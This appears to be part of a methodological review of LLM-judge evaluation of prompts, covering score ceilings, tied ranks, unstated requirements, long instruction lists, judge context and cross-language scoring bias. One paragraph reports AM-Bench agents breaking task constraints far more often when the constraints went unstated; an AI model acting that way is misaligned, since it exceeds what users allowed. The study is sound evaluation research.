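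Peng also reports a rank correlation of 0.695 between the judge's and the raters' fidelity scores, but only 0.251 (p = 0.053) for goal alignment. He picked the answers by the same scores he was comparing, so these figures can't confirm that the split is "not a measurement artefact", as he says they do in *Intent Signal Theory*.

Almost all of the judge's goal alignment scores can be worked out from the group averages. The first two groups contain 40 fives. The whole-prompt group averaged 4.90, so it must have nine fives and a four. The last group averaged 3.00 with no score above 3, so it must have ten threes. In total, 49 of the 60 answers tied at 5.

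Ties limit a rank correlation. For n different ranks, the sum of squared deviations from the average rank is (n³ − n)/12, which is 17,995 for 60 answers. A group of t tied answers removes (t³ − t)/12 of this, so the 49 fives remove 9,800 and the ten threes remove 82.5, leaving 8,112.5. If the raters' scores had no ties, the highest possible correlation would be

√(8,112.5 / 17,995) ≈ 0.67.

Even a judge whose scores never contradicted the raters' order would have reached only about 0.67.

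The figure of 0.251 also depends almost entirely on whether the raters scored eleven answers lower than the other 49. Rater A did, averaging 2.40 for the ten threes and 3.46 for the other 50 answers. Rater B scored the two groups almost the same, averaging 3.60 and 3.56. Because the raters disagreed this much, no judge could have closely matched their combined ranking.

The selection made goal alignment look worse in another way. Peng picked 25 of the 60 answers because they had full marks for goal alignment and low fidelity, so of the answers that scored 5, these were the most likely to disappoint a reader. Answers of this kind make up 42% of the sample but 25.7% of the Chinese answers. A random sample would probably give a higher correlation for goal alignment, although ties at 5 would still limit it.

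For fidelity, the selection may have raised the correlation. An answer with a 5 from the judge and a fidelity score between 0.8 and 0.9 could enter the sample only through the whole-prompt group, so middling scores are scarcer than in the full set. Leaving out the middle spreads the scores and makes two measures appear to agree more closely. If the relation is a straight line with the same scatter throughout, and the selection multiplies the standard deviation of one measure by k, a correlation of r becomes

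r′ = kr / √(1 − r² + k²r²).

For example, if r = 0.5 and k = 1.3, r′ is 0.60. The true effect could be smaller or larger, and a Spearman correlation won't follow this formula exactly. Still, some of the difference between 0.251 and 0.695 comes from how Peng chose the answers, but the published figures don't show how much.

The two correlations also measure agreement on different tasks. Checking whether a guide lists 15 attractions is easier than deciding whether it serves its reader, so people and judges should agree more on fidelity even if both scores are equally useful. A better test would correlate the judge's fidelity scores with the raters' goal alignment scores. The group averages suggest that the two are related, since the two groups with fidelity near 0.7 averaged 3.12 and 3.00 from the raters, and the two with fidelity above 0.85 both averaged 3.90.

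### Fidelity can reach the ceiling too

In a further experiment, Peng varied the importance given to each part of the prompt and scored the answers for fidelity and for satisfaction weighted by importance. When he swapped the most and least important parts, the satisfaction score for Kimi's answers to the business prompts fell from 3.67 to 2.17, while their fidelity score fell only from 0.996 to 0.988. A second judge gave the swapped version a perfect 1.000 for fidelity.

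In a note on these cases, Peng attributes the high fidelity to models filling the expected slots, which the fidelity score should ignore. Peng later writes in *Intent Signal Theory* that the swap lowered fidelity in every combination of domain and model, but the second judge's score for Kimi rose slightly, from 0.996. Satisfaction did fall every time. An answer can include all the requested content and still spend most of its length on what matters least to the user, and a score that checks each heading separately can miss this.

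## A fixed list of requirements applied to every prompt

In the deletion experiment, Peng checked answers against content he had removed from their prompts. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) had already used a broader version of this check in *What Prompts Don't Say*. They drew up a fixed list of requirements for each task and checked every answer against the whole list, whether or not the prompt had stated them. Leaving requirements out of a prompt therefore doesn't make it easier for its answers to get full marks.

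### Twenty checks for every answer

The three tasks were giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining computer code. For each, the researchers took candidate requirements from developers' published prompts and had GPT-4o suggest others by brainstorming and by looking for faults in smaller models' answers. Three people then picked the requirements they thought important, and a requirement needed at least one vote to stay. This left 20 per task, or 60 in all. The travel list includes considering the budget, mentioning visa rules and warning about the weather.

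Each prompt gave a one-line task and ten of the 20 requirements. The requirements rotated, so one prompt stated 1 to 10, the next 2 to 11, and so on, starting again from 1 after 20. Over 20 prompts, each requirement was stated ten times and left out ten times. Every prompt stated the same number of requirements, so the gap between a requirement's stated and unstated scores can't come from one group of prompts being more demanding.

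A validator returns a yes or no for each answer on each requirement. Some validators are short programs, such as one that counts characters, and others use GPT-4.1-mini to follow a written plan. One person reviewed 1,095 of GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts and agreed with 95.6% of them. The sample had equal numbers of yes and no verdicts where possible, so a validator could not have done well by always returning yes.

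The design doesn't remove vacuous scores completely. When a requirement doesn't apply, such as visa rules for a trip within one country, the validator is instructed to return "true". But whether a requirement applies usually depends on the traveller's question, and the questions are the same for every prompt. These automatic passes therefore raise scores by about the same amount in both conditions and cancel out of the difference.

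Questions that a requirement doesn't apply to pass automatically, which shrinks the measured difference between stating the requirement and leaving it out. Suppose a requirement applies to a share a of the questions, and answers meet it at rate s when the prompt states it and u when it doesn't. The validator's pass rates are then 1 − a + as and 1 − a + au, which differ by a(s − u). If a visa rule matters for a fifth of the questions, and answers meet it 90% of the time when it is stated and 10% when it isn't, the pass rates are 98% and 82%, so an 80-point difference on the questions where the rule matters becomes a 16-point difference overall.

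### Which wishes models guess

On average, the models met a requirement 22.6 points less often when the prompt left it out, and in the worst case 93.1 points less often. Yet in 41.1% of cases they met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, which Yang and colleagues count as guessing it. The rate depended heavily on the kind of requirement:

| Kind of requirement | Number in the list | Guessed when unstated |
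|---|---|---|
| Format | 5 | 70.7% |
| Content | 45 | 39.9% |
| Style | 10 | 32.0% |
| Applies to every request | 36 | 53.2% |
| Applies only to some requests | 24 | 22.9% |
| From developers' existing prompts | 21 | 65.2% |
| From brainstorming | 14 | 40.0% |
| From smaller models' errors | 25 | 21.5% |

(The numbers in the middle column are calculated from published percentages. The table sorts the same 60 requirements in three ways.)

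The format figure is less reliable than it looks because it comes from only five requirements. The low pass rate for conditional requirements is more convincing, because responses pass them automatically when they don't apply to the request, which should have raised the rate.

The overall rate of 41.1% doesn't generalize because it depends on how the researchers built the list. Two-fifths of the requirements came from mistakes that smaller models had made, and other models would probably miss many of those too. In two other tasks, health advice and lesson planning, the rate was 25.1%. Validator errors also matter near the 98% cut-off, because a validator that wrongly failed 3% of good answers would keep a requirement from ever counting as guessed.

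An answer to a short prompt can be polished and still unhelpful, partly because requirements differ in how many readers share them. Most readers want a summary at the start and a clear layout, and Yang and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to supply these by default. Very few people who ask about the market for electric bicycles want advice on spring stock, as the bicycle-shop owner does. A judge with a general rubric mostly scores what models supply anyway. Peng's results for deleted parts fit this account, since models recovered a missing method much more often than a missing audience.

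The same pattern appears in research reports. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, tested three research agents, which are systems that search for documents and write long reports with citations. They made complete questions vaguer by removing the scope, replacing technical terms with everyday words or dropping stated preferences. They then scored the answers to both versions against the complete question and calculated

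S(answer to the vague question; complete question) − S(answer to the complete question; complete question).

Because the reference stays the same, this is, apart from its sign, the answer effect that Peng's first experiment could not separate out. Coverage of what the complete question required fell significantly, even when only the scope or the technical terms had changed. Citation precision, the share of cited documents that supported the claims they accompanied, hardly changed. With the vaguest questions, it rose by 0.45 points for one agent and fell by 2.14 for another, neither significantly. A grader who checked only the citations would have found little wrong with the answers to the vague questions.

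The split can be much larger when agents act as well as write. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, 48 tasks to carry out with software tools, and checked the same constraints whether or not the instructions stated them. When the constraints were ambiguous or missing, the completion rate fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73.0 points. The researchers had given the agents tools for breaking the constraints, so the second drop would probably be smaller in ordinary writing tasks.

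Models also meet requirements less consistently when they have to guess them. Across prompts, the share of answers that met an unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9 points, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. After a model update, that share fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly double the rate for stated ones. One GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to write answers that were easy to skim. A simple prompt's score therefore depends a good deal on the model version's defaults, and a comparison with a detailed prompt may change with the next update.

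Repeating a request doesn't reliably reveal that a model is guessing at missing requirements, because it can make the same wrong assumption each time. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) found that coding models' answers varied more on average when a task description was incomplete, but that on many such tasks the models interpreted the description the same way every time.

### The cost of stating many requirements

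Unstated wishes often go unmet, but models also follow requirements less reliably when a prompt states many of them. Yang and colleagues tested prompts that stated 1, 5, 10 or 19 of 20 requirements. The models met a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time, but with 19 stated, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for the smaller Llama-3.3-70B.

Some requirements conflict. For example, explanations became less accessible to beginners when the prompt also told the model to describe error handling or software libraries. But other requirements were met less often without any obvious conflict. GPT-4o met the request for analogies and examples 81.3 points less often when it was part of the long list.

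This supports a rival explanation for Peng's Chinese results, that answers to his structured prompts lost marks because they missed things. In that case, the structured prompts could score lower even if the judge didn't inflate the simple prompt's score.

Whether such answers are worse for the user is another matter, and it depends on which list the grader uses. For the health and lesson-planning tasks, Yang and colleagues report that models met 95.0% of stated requirements when a prompt stated one, and 78.5% when it stated 19. They met unstated requirements 59.5% of the time in the main design. If that last rate also holds for prompts that state one or 19, the shares of all 20 requirements met are

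(95.0 + 19 × 59.5) / 20 ≈ 61% and (19 × 78.5 + 59.5) / 20 ≈ 78%.

| What the grader checks | Prompt stating 1 requirement | Prompt stating 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the requirements in that prompt | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| All 20 requirements (estimate) | 61% | 78% |

The short prompt scores 16.5 points higher when the grader checks each answer against its own prompt, and about 16 points lower when the grader checks every answer against the full list. The estimate is rough, since the unstated rate may change with the length of the list, but the gap is large enough to remain despite a fair amount of error. Peng's constraint adherence score works like the first row of the table. A real fall in compliance can therefore contribute to a simple prompt's lead even when the detailed prompt gives the user more of what they want.

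Stating fewer requirements can also raise the score on the full list. Yang and colleagues used a search program to choose which requirements to state for Llama-3.3-70B, and it dropped about half of them. Scores on all 20 requirements, including the dropped ones, averaged 3.8 points higher than with prompts that stated 19. Most of the gain came from product descriptions, which rose from 83.5% to 92.2%. The gains of 1.9 points for code and 0.7 for travel were smaller than the variation between prompts. Vacuous marks can't explain the improvement, because the same checks were applied to both sets of prompts. But the shorter prompts still stated roughly nine well-chosen requirements, so the result is little evidence in favour of single-sentence prompts.

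The rival explanation accounts less well for the rest of Peng's composite. His simple prompt also led on specificity and overall quality, and missed instructions explain this only if a long list makes the whole answer worse. The evidence on that is mixed and comes from tasks that are not much like writing a market report. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, added up to six style rules to programming problems, and the share of programs that passed their tests stayed fairly stable. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, cites an experiment by Mittal in which one model's accuracy on arithmetic problems dropped from 93% to 27% when it also had to follow rules about the form of its answer.

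Harada and colleagues also found that an LLM judge can hide much of the fall in compliance. They gave models the same writing tasks with one to ten added instructions and counted an answer as correct only if it followed all of them. The next table compares a program's verdicts with GPT-4o's. The last two columns are calculated from the published results, assuming that a model follows each of n instructions independently with probability p, so the share of fully correct answers is pⁿ.

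| Instructions | All followed, by program | All followed, by judge | Implied rate for each, by program | Implied rate for each, by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4% | 81.5% | 89% | 96% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 65.7% | 86% | 96% |

Models followed each instruction less reliably as the list grew by the program's count, but equally reliably with five and ten instructions by the judge's. The judge missed many violations, and a prompt with more instructions gives it more violations to miss. If Peng's judge did the same, his structured prompts scored too high on constraint adherence, while the simple prompts got full marks automatically. These two errors bias the comparison in opposite directions, and his data can't show which was larger.

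The decline is well established, and *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes it as "multiply-replicated". Newer models handle long lists better, though not perfectly. According to Kutomanov, the reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed instructions almost flawlessly up to a critical number before their performance fell, and when given 500 instructions, no model in that test followed more than 68% of them. GPT-5 met every criterion in 77.9% of a set of expert-written conversations with up to 20 criteria each. A structured prompt with a dozen requirements probably lowers a current model's score by less than the 19 points Llama lost. It may well have lowered the scores of Peng's models more, since DeepSeek-V3 was one of the ten models whose performance fell in the experiments by Harada and colleagues.

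### Giving the judge the missing context

A fixed list works when researchers can say in advance what a good answer needs. Malaviya and colleagues worked with requests that had no such list, so they invented a plausible user for each one. Someone asking for a trip to Switzerland, for example, might be travelling with family on a mid-range budget. Language models wrote follow-up questions and several possible answers to each, and GPT-4o picked a consistent set of answers. The researchers recruited 251 people on the crowdsourcing platform Prolific to check a sample, with three people per request. The majority judged about 76% of the questions important and 90% of the answer sets realistic.

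Their most useful comparison keeps the answers fixed and changes only what the evaluators know. Any change in the winner is then a reference effect. The table gives the percentage of requests won by each model of a pair, with ties making up the rest:

| Pair | Evaluators | No context | Evaluators have context | Evaluators and models have context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o – Gemini 1.5 Flash | Models | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
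| | People | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet – Llama 3.1 405B | Models | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| | People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B – Jamba 1.5 Large | Models | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |
| | People | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |

When only the evaluators got the context, LLM judges changed their preferred model in all three pairs, although Claude and Llama had been almost level. People preferred the same models as before, and their preferences reversed in two pairs only when the models also had the context and could write different answers. The human results rest on fewer than 100 requests per comparison, so a modest effect of giving evaluators the context could have gone unnoticed.

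The difference matters for Peng's goal alignment scores, which came from an LLM judge that had a specification for one condition and a guess for the other. LLM judges can evidently change their verdict on identical answers when they are told what the user wanted, but the new verdict isn't always better. With context, the judges' ties fell from 6–8% of requests to under 1%, while people's ties became more common in two of the three pairs. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that LLM judges check off the listed details one by one, which magnifies small differences between answers.

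The gains in agreement also call for caution. Giving context only to the evaluators raised agreement by 8 to 11 points among LLM judges and by 3 to 5 points among people, but none of the increases among people was statistically significant. Judges who share a checklist tend to agree whether or not it describes what the user cares about, and no real user supplied this one.

The researchers also had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well GPT-4o's default answers would suit different kinds of user. The answers seemed to suit people with basic knowledge of the subject better than experts, and Western users with middle or high incomes better than others. This is weak evidence that a default answer serves an assumed typical user, because Gemini's ratings correlated with people's at between 0.28 and 0.65.

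Neither study tests Peng's main claim directly. Yang and colleagues checked answers against individual requirements, and even their shortest prompts stated one. Malaviya and colleagues had evaluators choose only between answers to the same kind of prompt. Neither study gave answers to simple and detailed prompts a composite score from 1 to 5, so they can't show whether the scores for simple prompts are too high, or by how much. Yang and colleagues have released their data, so researchers could have a judge score the answers to the one-requirement and 19-requirement prompts on a general rubric, then check whether the judge's ranking matches the results on the full list of requirements.

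## Comparing scores across languages

Researchers often repeat a prompting experiment in several languages to see whether an effect holds in all of them. If they compare raw scores, they assume that a 4 in Japanese means the same as a 4 in English. But a judge may score more generously in one language than in another, and the difference then looks like a difference in quality. A rubric written in one language can also lead a judge to underrate good answers in another.

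### The same answers in 23 languages

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, measured judges' generosity by keeping the content of the answers fixed. They used RewardBench, which pairs each English prompt with a better and a worse answer, and professional translations of it into 22 other languages. They scored only the worse answers, whose scores vary more, so that a ceiling would not hide differences between languages.

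Four of the eight evaluators were LLM judges, prompted in the language of the answer to give a score from 1 to 5. The other four were reward models, which developers train on preferences between answers and use mainly to train other models. A reward model takes a request and an answer, without grading instructions, and outputs a single number.

Language affected the scores of all eight evaluators (p < 0.001). The prompted judges' average ranged from 3.20 for Italian to 3.71 for Hindi. This 0.51 gap is about twice the 0.26 gap between Peng's simple and structured prompts on goal alignment in Chinese. The next table gives each judge's average across the four task types, calculated from the published results.

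| Judge | English | Chinese | Japanese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 3.84 | 4.07 | 4.00 | 4.32 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.97 | 3.14 | 3.39 | 3.57 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 3.28 | 3.46 | 3.64 | 3.77 |
| M-Prometheus 14B | 2.92 | 2.67 | 2.80 | 3.18 |
| All four | 3.25 | 3.33 | 3.46 | 3.71 |

All four judges were most generous in Hindi, but they disagreed about the other languages. M-Prometheus, the only one trained to judge in many languages, scored English above Chinese and Japanese, while the other three scored it below both. Zhou and colleagues tested two more judges on some of the tasks, and Japanese was one of the three languages that one of them, GPT-4.1-mini, judged most strictly. A correction worked out for one judge could therefore make another judge's scores worse.

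Peng's English composites for simple prompts were lower than his Chinese and Japanese ones. Results from most of the judges in this study would predict that, but Peng's gaps were much larger than the differences found here. This study did not test his judge, DeepSeek-V3.

The reward models showed a clearer pattern, tending to score a language higher the smaller its share of web pages (rank correlation −0.81). On a common scale, their averages ran from −0.54 for English to +0.54 for Greek. Zhou and colleagues conclude that evaluators are more generous in lower-resource languages, which have less text available for training. "Lower" is relative, because in the study's list none of the 23 languages falls below the middle level, and Hindi and Arabic count as high-resource.

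The prompted judges' instructions were worded differently across languages, which could have changed their scores. The reward models also help to rule out this explanation, because they had no instructions and still favoured several of the same languages. Translation of the answers is another possible cause. If translators tidied up clumsy wording in the worse answers, the English originals would score lowest, but that would not easily explain why Hindi scored above Italian, since both are translations.

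### Why a judge might be generous, and a partial correction

Zhou and colleagues suggest that an evaluator that is less sure what good writing looks like in a language gives higher scores there. They write the score of answer i in language ℓ as

score = f(i) + β × NLL + b(ℓ) + noise,

where f(i) is what the content deserves and b(ℓ) is a fixed bonus for the language. NLL, the negative log-likelihood, is the sum of −log P over the pieces of text in the answer, where P is the probability the underlying language model gives each piece. It is larger when the text surprises the model more.

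Languages with a higher average NLL received higher scores from the reward models (rank correlation 0.81 across all four models combined). But NLL didn't account for the whole language effect, and its relation to scores within a single language was inconsistent. On a set of difficult chat tasks, one reward model gave answers with higher NLL higher scores in all 23 languages, while another gave them lower scores in all 23. Uncertainty may contribute to the bias, but these results don't show that it is the cause.

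If an evaluator adds the same bonus to every answer in a language, the usual test won't detect it. That test measures how often the evaluator scores the better of two answers higher, and the bonus doesn't change their order. The bonus matters when one pass mark applies to every language. Zhou and colleagues set the pass mark at the median score, and the share of answers that passed differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points. One reward model ordered safety answers correctly 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but it passed 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

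Their correction subtracts each language's estimated bonus, which is its average score minus the average over all languages. They report that this removed 100% of the variance between the language averages, but subtracting each group's deviation always makes the group averages equal. Pass rates are a better test. The average gap in pass rates between the languages scored most and least generously fell from 33.4 points to 11.6.

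A fixed correction can't remove the rest, partly because scores varied more in some languages than in others. After the correction, the reward models' scores had a standard deviation of 5.92 in English and 4.69 in Persian, and 18.8% of the remaining variance came from particular answers scoring higher or lower in particular languages. The correction also depends on identifying the language, which can fail when text mixes two languages. With Hindi content inside an English prompt, a standard language detector labelled 44% of the prompts as English, and the share that passed rose from 50% to 75%.

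The correction is also safe only when the answers are the same in every language. In a prompting experiment, the models write new answers in each language, and the answers in some languages may really be better. Subtracting each language's average would then remove the real difference along with the judge's bonus. Researchers could instead estimate the bonus from a separate set of translated answers and subtract it from the experiment's scores, as long as they use the same judge and instructions.

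### Translated instructions help one judge and hurt another

In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) tested how much the judge's instructions matter. They combined nine ways of instructing a judge with four judges and 27 languages, 18 of them low-resource African languages. The judges rated translations, summaries, answers to questions and solutions to maths problems on a scale of 1 to 5, producing more than a million valid scores.

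Most of these texts were gold references, which people write as examples of good answers. The judges scored them as if a model had produced them. References should be good in every language, so the researchers could attribute most differences in score to the judge, its instructions or the language. One exception was SSA-MTE, a set of translations into African languages that came from translation systems and varied in quality.

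The simplest strategy gave the judge only a task, a rubric and the text. Others added scored examples, a request for step-by-step reasoning or an instruction to act as an expert. Three strategies dealt with language directly. One kept the instructions in English and added that the judge should not penalise other languages, another translated the instructions, and the third had the judge translate the text into English before scoring it.

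For each of these factors, Mehrabi and colleagues calculated η², its share of the variation in scores, by dividing the factor's sum of squares by the total sum of squares. The interaction of judge and strategy measures how much a strategy's effect varies between judges.

| Factor | All tasks | Translation | Translation without SSA-MTE | Summaries | Questions | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
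| Judge | 8.7% | 0.6% | 4.8% | 43.8% | 25.1% | 22.2% |
| Strategy | 1.2% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 5.7% | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| Judge and strategy interacting | 5.6% | 1.7% | 11.4% | 16.5% | 24.7% | 29.7% |
| Language (separate analysis) | 4.3% | 32.5% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 1.2% | 1.0% |

The choice of judge explained about seven times as much variation as the choice of strategy. The interaction between judge and strategy was also larger than the strategy's own effect in every column, so instructions that work well with one judge may work badly with another.

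For translation, language's share is 32.5% with the system translations included and 3.0% without them. Those translations probably differed in quality between languages, so the larger figure reflects both those differences and any bias in the judges.

The small percentages elsewhere don't show that judges treat languages alike. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, language explains only about 1% of the variation in the prompted judges' scores (calculated from their published F statistics), even though the language averages differ by half a point. The share is small because scores vary so much from answer to answer. The half-point difference still matters when comparing averages, because most of that variation cancels out.

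Translating the instructions raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 compared with the simplest strategy and lowered Aya's by 0.32. Gemma's gain is hard to interpret because its scores with the simplest instructions were so low, averaging only 2.29 for human-written answers to questions. Something about those instructions evidently lowered its scores, since most of the other strategies also brought them into line with the other judges'.

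Aya's scores fell most in Yoruba, by 2.16 points. Native speakers had checked the translated instructions for only some languages, so a poor translation may explain part of that drop. But Aya also lost 1.19 points in Persian, where the researchers describe the instructions as verified. On SSA-MTE, where people had also rated the translations, Aya's rank correlation with the human ratings fell from 0.326 with English instructions to 0.219 with translated ones, while Gemma's rose from 0.406 to 0.455.

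An average over tasks can hide a large bias. With translated instructions, English scored only 0.009 higher than the low-resource languages overall, but it scored 0.670 higher in translation and 0.466 lower in maths. The maths result is less reliable because it comes from only eight problems per language. Across the strategies, the overall gap ran from 0.130 in favour of the low-resource languages to 0.206 in favour of English. These results don't directly contradict the pattern Zhou and colleagues found, since many of the texts differed between languages, but they don't support extending it to languages with far less text.

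### Good material can fill the top of the scale

The gold references scored above 4.5 on average for questions and for translation, so even large differences between instructions could barely show in the scores. Such a ceiling could arise because a judge gives almost everything a high score or because the texts are good.

Mehrabi and colleagues checked this by having judges score real model outputs from AfroBench, a benchmark for African languages. The next table combines the scores for translation and summaries. The figures in brackets, calculated for this report, show each standard deviation as a share of the largest one possible at that mean, using the limit for single scores derived at the start.

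| Judge | References, mean | References, SD | Model outputs, mean | Model outputs, SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 4.35 | 0.68 (46%) | 3.68 | 1.41 (75%) |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.42 | 0.61 (43%) | 3.35 | 1.03 (52%) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.31 | 0.72 (48%) | 3.32 | 1.18 (60%) |

All three judges that scored both sets gave the model outputs a lower average and a wider spread. They used the lower part of the scale when the texts were weaker, so the material caused the crowding here. The spread also grew more than the extra headroom alone would explain.

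The test compares different texts, so it can't show how accurately the judges separated good outputs from bad ones. Some of the wider spread could be error. The translation instructions may also have made the references unusually easy to score. In the sample instructions, the judge sees the reference translation beside the text being graded. If the researchers used these instructions unchanged, a judge scoring a reference would have read the same sentence twice and had little reason to give it less than a 5.

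People wrote the reference answers as examples of good answers, which is an independent reason to expect high scores. There is no similar reason to expect full marks for answers to a one-sentence prompt, so scores bunched near the top of the scale need a separate explanation in that case.

### An English rubric can penalise answers in other languages

A generous judge raises scores in some languages, but a rubric written in a different language from the answers can lower them. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with grading criteria written in English. In exploratory checks, English answers to Spanish requests often scored higher than Spanish answers, and translating the criteria into Spanish raised the Spanish answers' average. The main experiments therefore used only the English conversations.

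The first check doesn't isolate the rubric, because the models may have written better answers in English. The second is more informative, since only the criteria changed. But a judge may grade more leniently when the criteria are in Spanish, so a higher score doesn't prove that the translation made the grading fairer. Liu and colleagues give no figures for either check and treat the results as a reason for caution.

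They cite a larger study in Japanese, *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark* (Hisada, Endo and colleagues, 2025), which used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations with criteria written by doctors for each one. An answer gains points for meeting some criteria and loses points for meeting others, such as giving dangerous advice. Its score is its total divided by the maximum possible. GPT-4.1 translated the conversations into Japanese, answered them in Japanese, and graded its own answers against the English criteria.

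The average was 0.446, compared with 0.479 in English. The score for following instructions fell much more, from 0.631 to 0.395, while accuracy fell from 0.604 to 0.536. Hisada and colleagues infer that the model kept most of its medical knowledge but that its answers didn't match the wording the English criteria required.

The overall drop of 0.033 is weak evidence by itself. The English score came from the original HealthBench study, and Hisada and colleagues ran the Japanese test only once. They also kept negative scores, which they say the original study raised to zero. If that study did this for each answer separately, this difference alone would lower the Japanese average relative to the English one.

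In the main example, a patient newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes asks what to eat. The Japanese answer recommended tofu and natto (fermented soybeans) as sources of protein, and it failed a criterion that listed foods such as tempeh, cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. The list is a poor fit for Japan, but the criterion also required advice to eat more protein to feel full, and the judge marked that advice as missing. The answer might therefore have failed even with a Japanese list of foods.

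Other criteria required the phone number of an American or Russian crisis line, or rewarded advice on using a strong steroid without a doctor's supervision. The steroid requires a prescription in Japan, so a good Japanese answer should not earn the points for that advice.

To estimate how common such problems were, Hisada and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the benchmark. It labeled 82% of the conversations but only 39% of the criteria as directly applicable to Japan. The figure for criteria probably overstates the problem. The counts for criteria add up to exactly 5,000, the number of conversations, which suggests that the model classified all the criteria for a conversation together. One unsuitable criterion could then have counted against the whole set. No Japanese medical expert checked the classifications, although *JHealthBench-L* (2026) has since provided a Japanese version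 reviewed by clinicians.

A rubric mismatch is less of a problem when comparing two models that answer in the same language. LLM-jp-3.1, a Japanese model, scored −0.062 on the same Japanese conversations, about half a point below GPT-4.1. Both models' answers were scored against the same English criteria, so the mismatch is unlikely to explain much of that gap.

### A constant bonus can make an effect look smaller

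Comparing two prompts within one language also removes a judge's fixed bonus for that language, but only if the bonus doesn't push scores past the top of the scale. Suppose a structured prompt, C, improves answers by 0.4 over a simple prompt, A, in two languages, and all answers to the same prompt are equally good. The judge scores the first language accurately and adds 0.5 to every score in the second.

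| | First language | Second language, without a maximum | Second language, as scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.3 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| C | 4.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| C's lead | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Structured prompts work equally well in both languages, but C's lead appears to halve in the second because the maximum of 5 removed 0.2 from C's score and nothing from A's. A researcher could easily mistake this for the prompts helping less in that language. Equal inflation also shrinks a lead when answers vary, as in the earlier worked case.

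Subtracting the bonus afterwards doesn't repair the comparison. Here it lowers the second language's scores to 4.3 for A and 4.5 for C, which corrects A's score but leaves C's lead at only 0.2, so C still appears to work worse in the second language than in the first. Dividing each lead by the distance from A's score to the maximum overcorrects. C then closes 57% of that distance in the first language and 100% in the second, so structured prompts seem to help more where the judge inflates scores.

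In the same scores, the ceiling also makes quality falsely appear to depend less on language with the structured prompt. A's scores differ by 0.5 between the languages and C's by only 0.3, but the judge's bonus created both differences, and the ceiling made C's smaller. The ceiling may have had the same effect in Peng's experiment with Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini.

One prompt's lead over another can shrink even when no score is near the maximum, if the judge's scores span a narrower range in one language. The standard deviation of the reward models' scores in Persian was 79% of that in English. If the difference between two prompts shrank in the same proportion, a lead of 0.4 in English would be about 0.32 in Persian.

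The bias can also differ between prompts in the same language. Suppose the Japanese diabetes patient's structured prompt asks for a diet that includes cottage cheese and Greek yogurt, while the simple prompt only asks what to eat. Answers to the structured prompt would match the English criterion more closely, while answers to the simple prompt that recommend tofu and natto would lose the point. The structured prompt would score higher even if both diets were equally good for the patient.

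## Finding why scores crowd at the top and recovering hidden differences

In the African-language experiment, the judges gave weaker texts lower scores, so good material had caused the crowding. A lenient judge or a rubric that covers the wrong qualities can also crowd scores at the top. Researchers can replace a lenient judge, but they have to change a rubric that leaves out a quality, because no judge can give marks for it.

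### The same solutions, two families of judges

In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) had four LLM judges score solutions to research-level mathematics problems on a scale of 1 to 10. Each problem had ten solutions, one by an expert and nine by language models, and people had confirmed that five were wrong. The judges all used the same prompt, which reserves a 10 for a completely correct and rigorous solution.

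The two GPT-OSS judges, open models from OpenAI, used a wide range of the scale. The two Qwen judges, from Alibaba, gave scores heavily concentrated near 10, especially the larger model. Half of the solutions were wrong, and the GPT-OSS judges gave the same solutions more varied scores, so the crowding came from the Qwen judges.

Their scores still held useful information. Each judge scored every solution 64 times, and Son and colleagues averaged the results. The next table shows how often a correct solution had a higher average score than a wrong one (counting a tie as half) and how often the top-ranked solution was correct.

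| Judge | Scores | Correct above wrong | Top-ranked solution correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Spread out | 71.4% | 67.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Spread out | 69.0% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | Near 10 | 69.5% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | Near 10 | 65.8% | 61.3% |

The larger Qwen judge ordered pairs about as well as the GPT-OSS judges, probably because its scores were averaged over many runs. Suppose a judge gives a correct solution a 10 in 60 of 64 runs and a wrong one a 10 in 50 of 64, with a 9 in every other run. A single run of each would tie about three times in four, but the averages over all 64 runs are 9.94 and 9.78. The Qwen judges did worse at picking the single best solution, perhaps because their scores crowd at the top, though they may also be poorer judges of mathematics.

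### Criteria that missed what teachers noticed

*Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* compared three ways of generating school lessons with language models: a single short prompt, a pipeline of specialised agents, and a group of agents that discussed one another's drafts. An LLM judge graded 120 lessons on four criteria from a published rubric. It gave every lesson full marks for matching the learning objectives and for active learning.

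Twenty teachers used the same rubric, and their average totals were also close, from 9.05 to 10.05 out of 11. Their written comments differed much more. The teachers wrote that handouts from the single prompt needed a lot of editing, called some of the pipeline's lessons generic, and praised the discussion system for its creativity and ready-made worksheets. The rubric has no criterion for originality or for how much work a lesson saves, so the scores did not capture these differences.

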